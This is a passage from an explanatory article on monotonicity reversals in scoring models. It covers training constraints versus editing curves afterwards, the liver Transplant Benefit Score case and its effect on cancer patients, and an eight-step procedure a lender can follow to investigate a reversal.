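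For this reason, the developers usually recommend training without constraints and editing the curves afterwards. They make exceptions for investigations and for cases where the true relation is certain to be monotone, as in some physical systems. Some users in the thread disagree because they work in regulated industries and want the guarantee during training. One developer accepts that constraints in training are best if every feature must be monotone. When the curves are edited afterwards, someone sees the reversal before removing it, but the lender can get the same benefit by training an unconstrained model first.

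### Do reversals predict errors after deployment?

There is very little direct evidence on whether reversals predict errors in use. No published study seems to have measured the worst-case nonmonotonicity of many models before deployment and then compared it with their errors after deployment. Such a study would need models with similar test accuracy, since poor models are likely to have both more reversals and more errors. The closest evidence is the modest correlation between violations of the monotone rule and forecasting error in language models.

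The liver Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) is a single case, but it shows that a reversal can have serious consequences. Narayanan and colleagues quote a finding that patients with cancer "were rarely allocated livers by the TBS model" in its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic. In the year that NHS Blood and Transplant used for its simulations, these patients made up 21% of the waiting list and received 12% of the transplants, including transplants allocated by other routes.

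The simulations also show how overall results can conceal such a problem:

| Version of the score | Livers for which a cancer patient came top | Patients who died or became too ill | Estimated patient-years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use at the time | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Recommended update | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

The update tripled the share of livers offered first to cancer patients, but it hardly changed the number of deaths and removals and lowered the estimated years of life by about 5%. That estimate comes from a survival model, so it isn't a reliable measure of whether the update helped. Still, a developer who looked only at total deaths or total life-years would have had no reason to fix the reversal. Narayanan and colleagues also report that follow-up studies found the original algorithm saved more lives than the system it replaced, so a model can have a serious reversal and still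 be an improvement overall.

Patient outcomes under the National Liver Offering Scheme can't isolate the effect of removing the reversal, because the pandemic and other changes fall within the same period. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023 the scheme also set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although that effect was statistically significant. The share of patients who died or became too ill within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% across the years of the scheme, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

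### How to investigate a reversal

A lender that finds a violating pair could proceed as follows:

1. Run both inputs again on the model in use. Check what each value means in the data, especially zeros and missing entries.
2. Ask whether an applicant could have these inputs. If other features would have to change too, change them and rerun the pair. When the woman's income rises, for example, her debt ratio should fall.
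3. Ask the people who chose the direction whether it is a fact, a norm or a habit, and what evidence would change their minds. Do this before looking at repayment data, so that the answer doesn't depend on what the data show.
4. Make the same change for all recent applicants. Record how many scores fall, by how much, and how many cross the cut-off.
5. If the direction is a norm and real applicants are losing loans, correct their scores immediately. The upper envelope can do this while the investigation continues.
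6. Look for the cause. Retrain the model on new customers, compare repayment on either side of the drop, check who assigned the labels, and add any variable that might be missing.
7. Choose a remedy that fits the cause. A constraint suits noise, but biased labels and coding errors need better data. If the expectation was a habit and the reversal keeps appearing in good data, change the expectation.
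8. Test the new model with related features changing together, and check its calibration on new customers, both overall and within groups.
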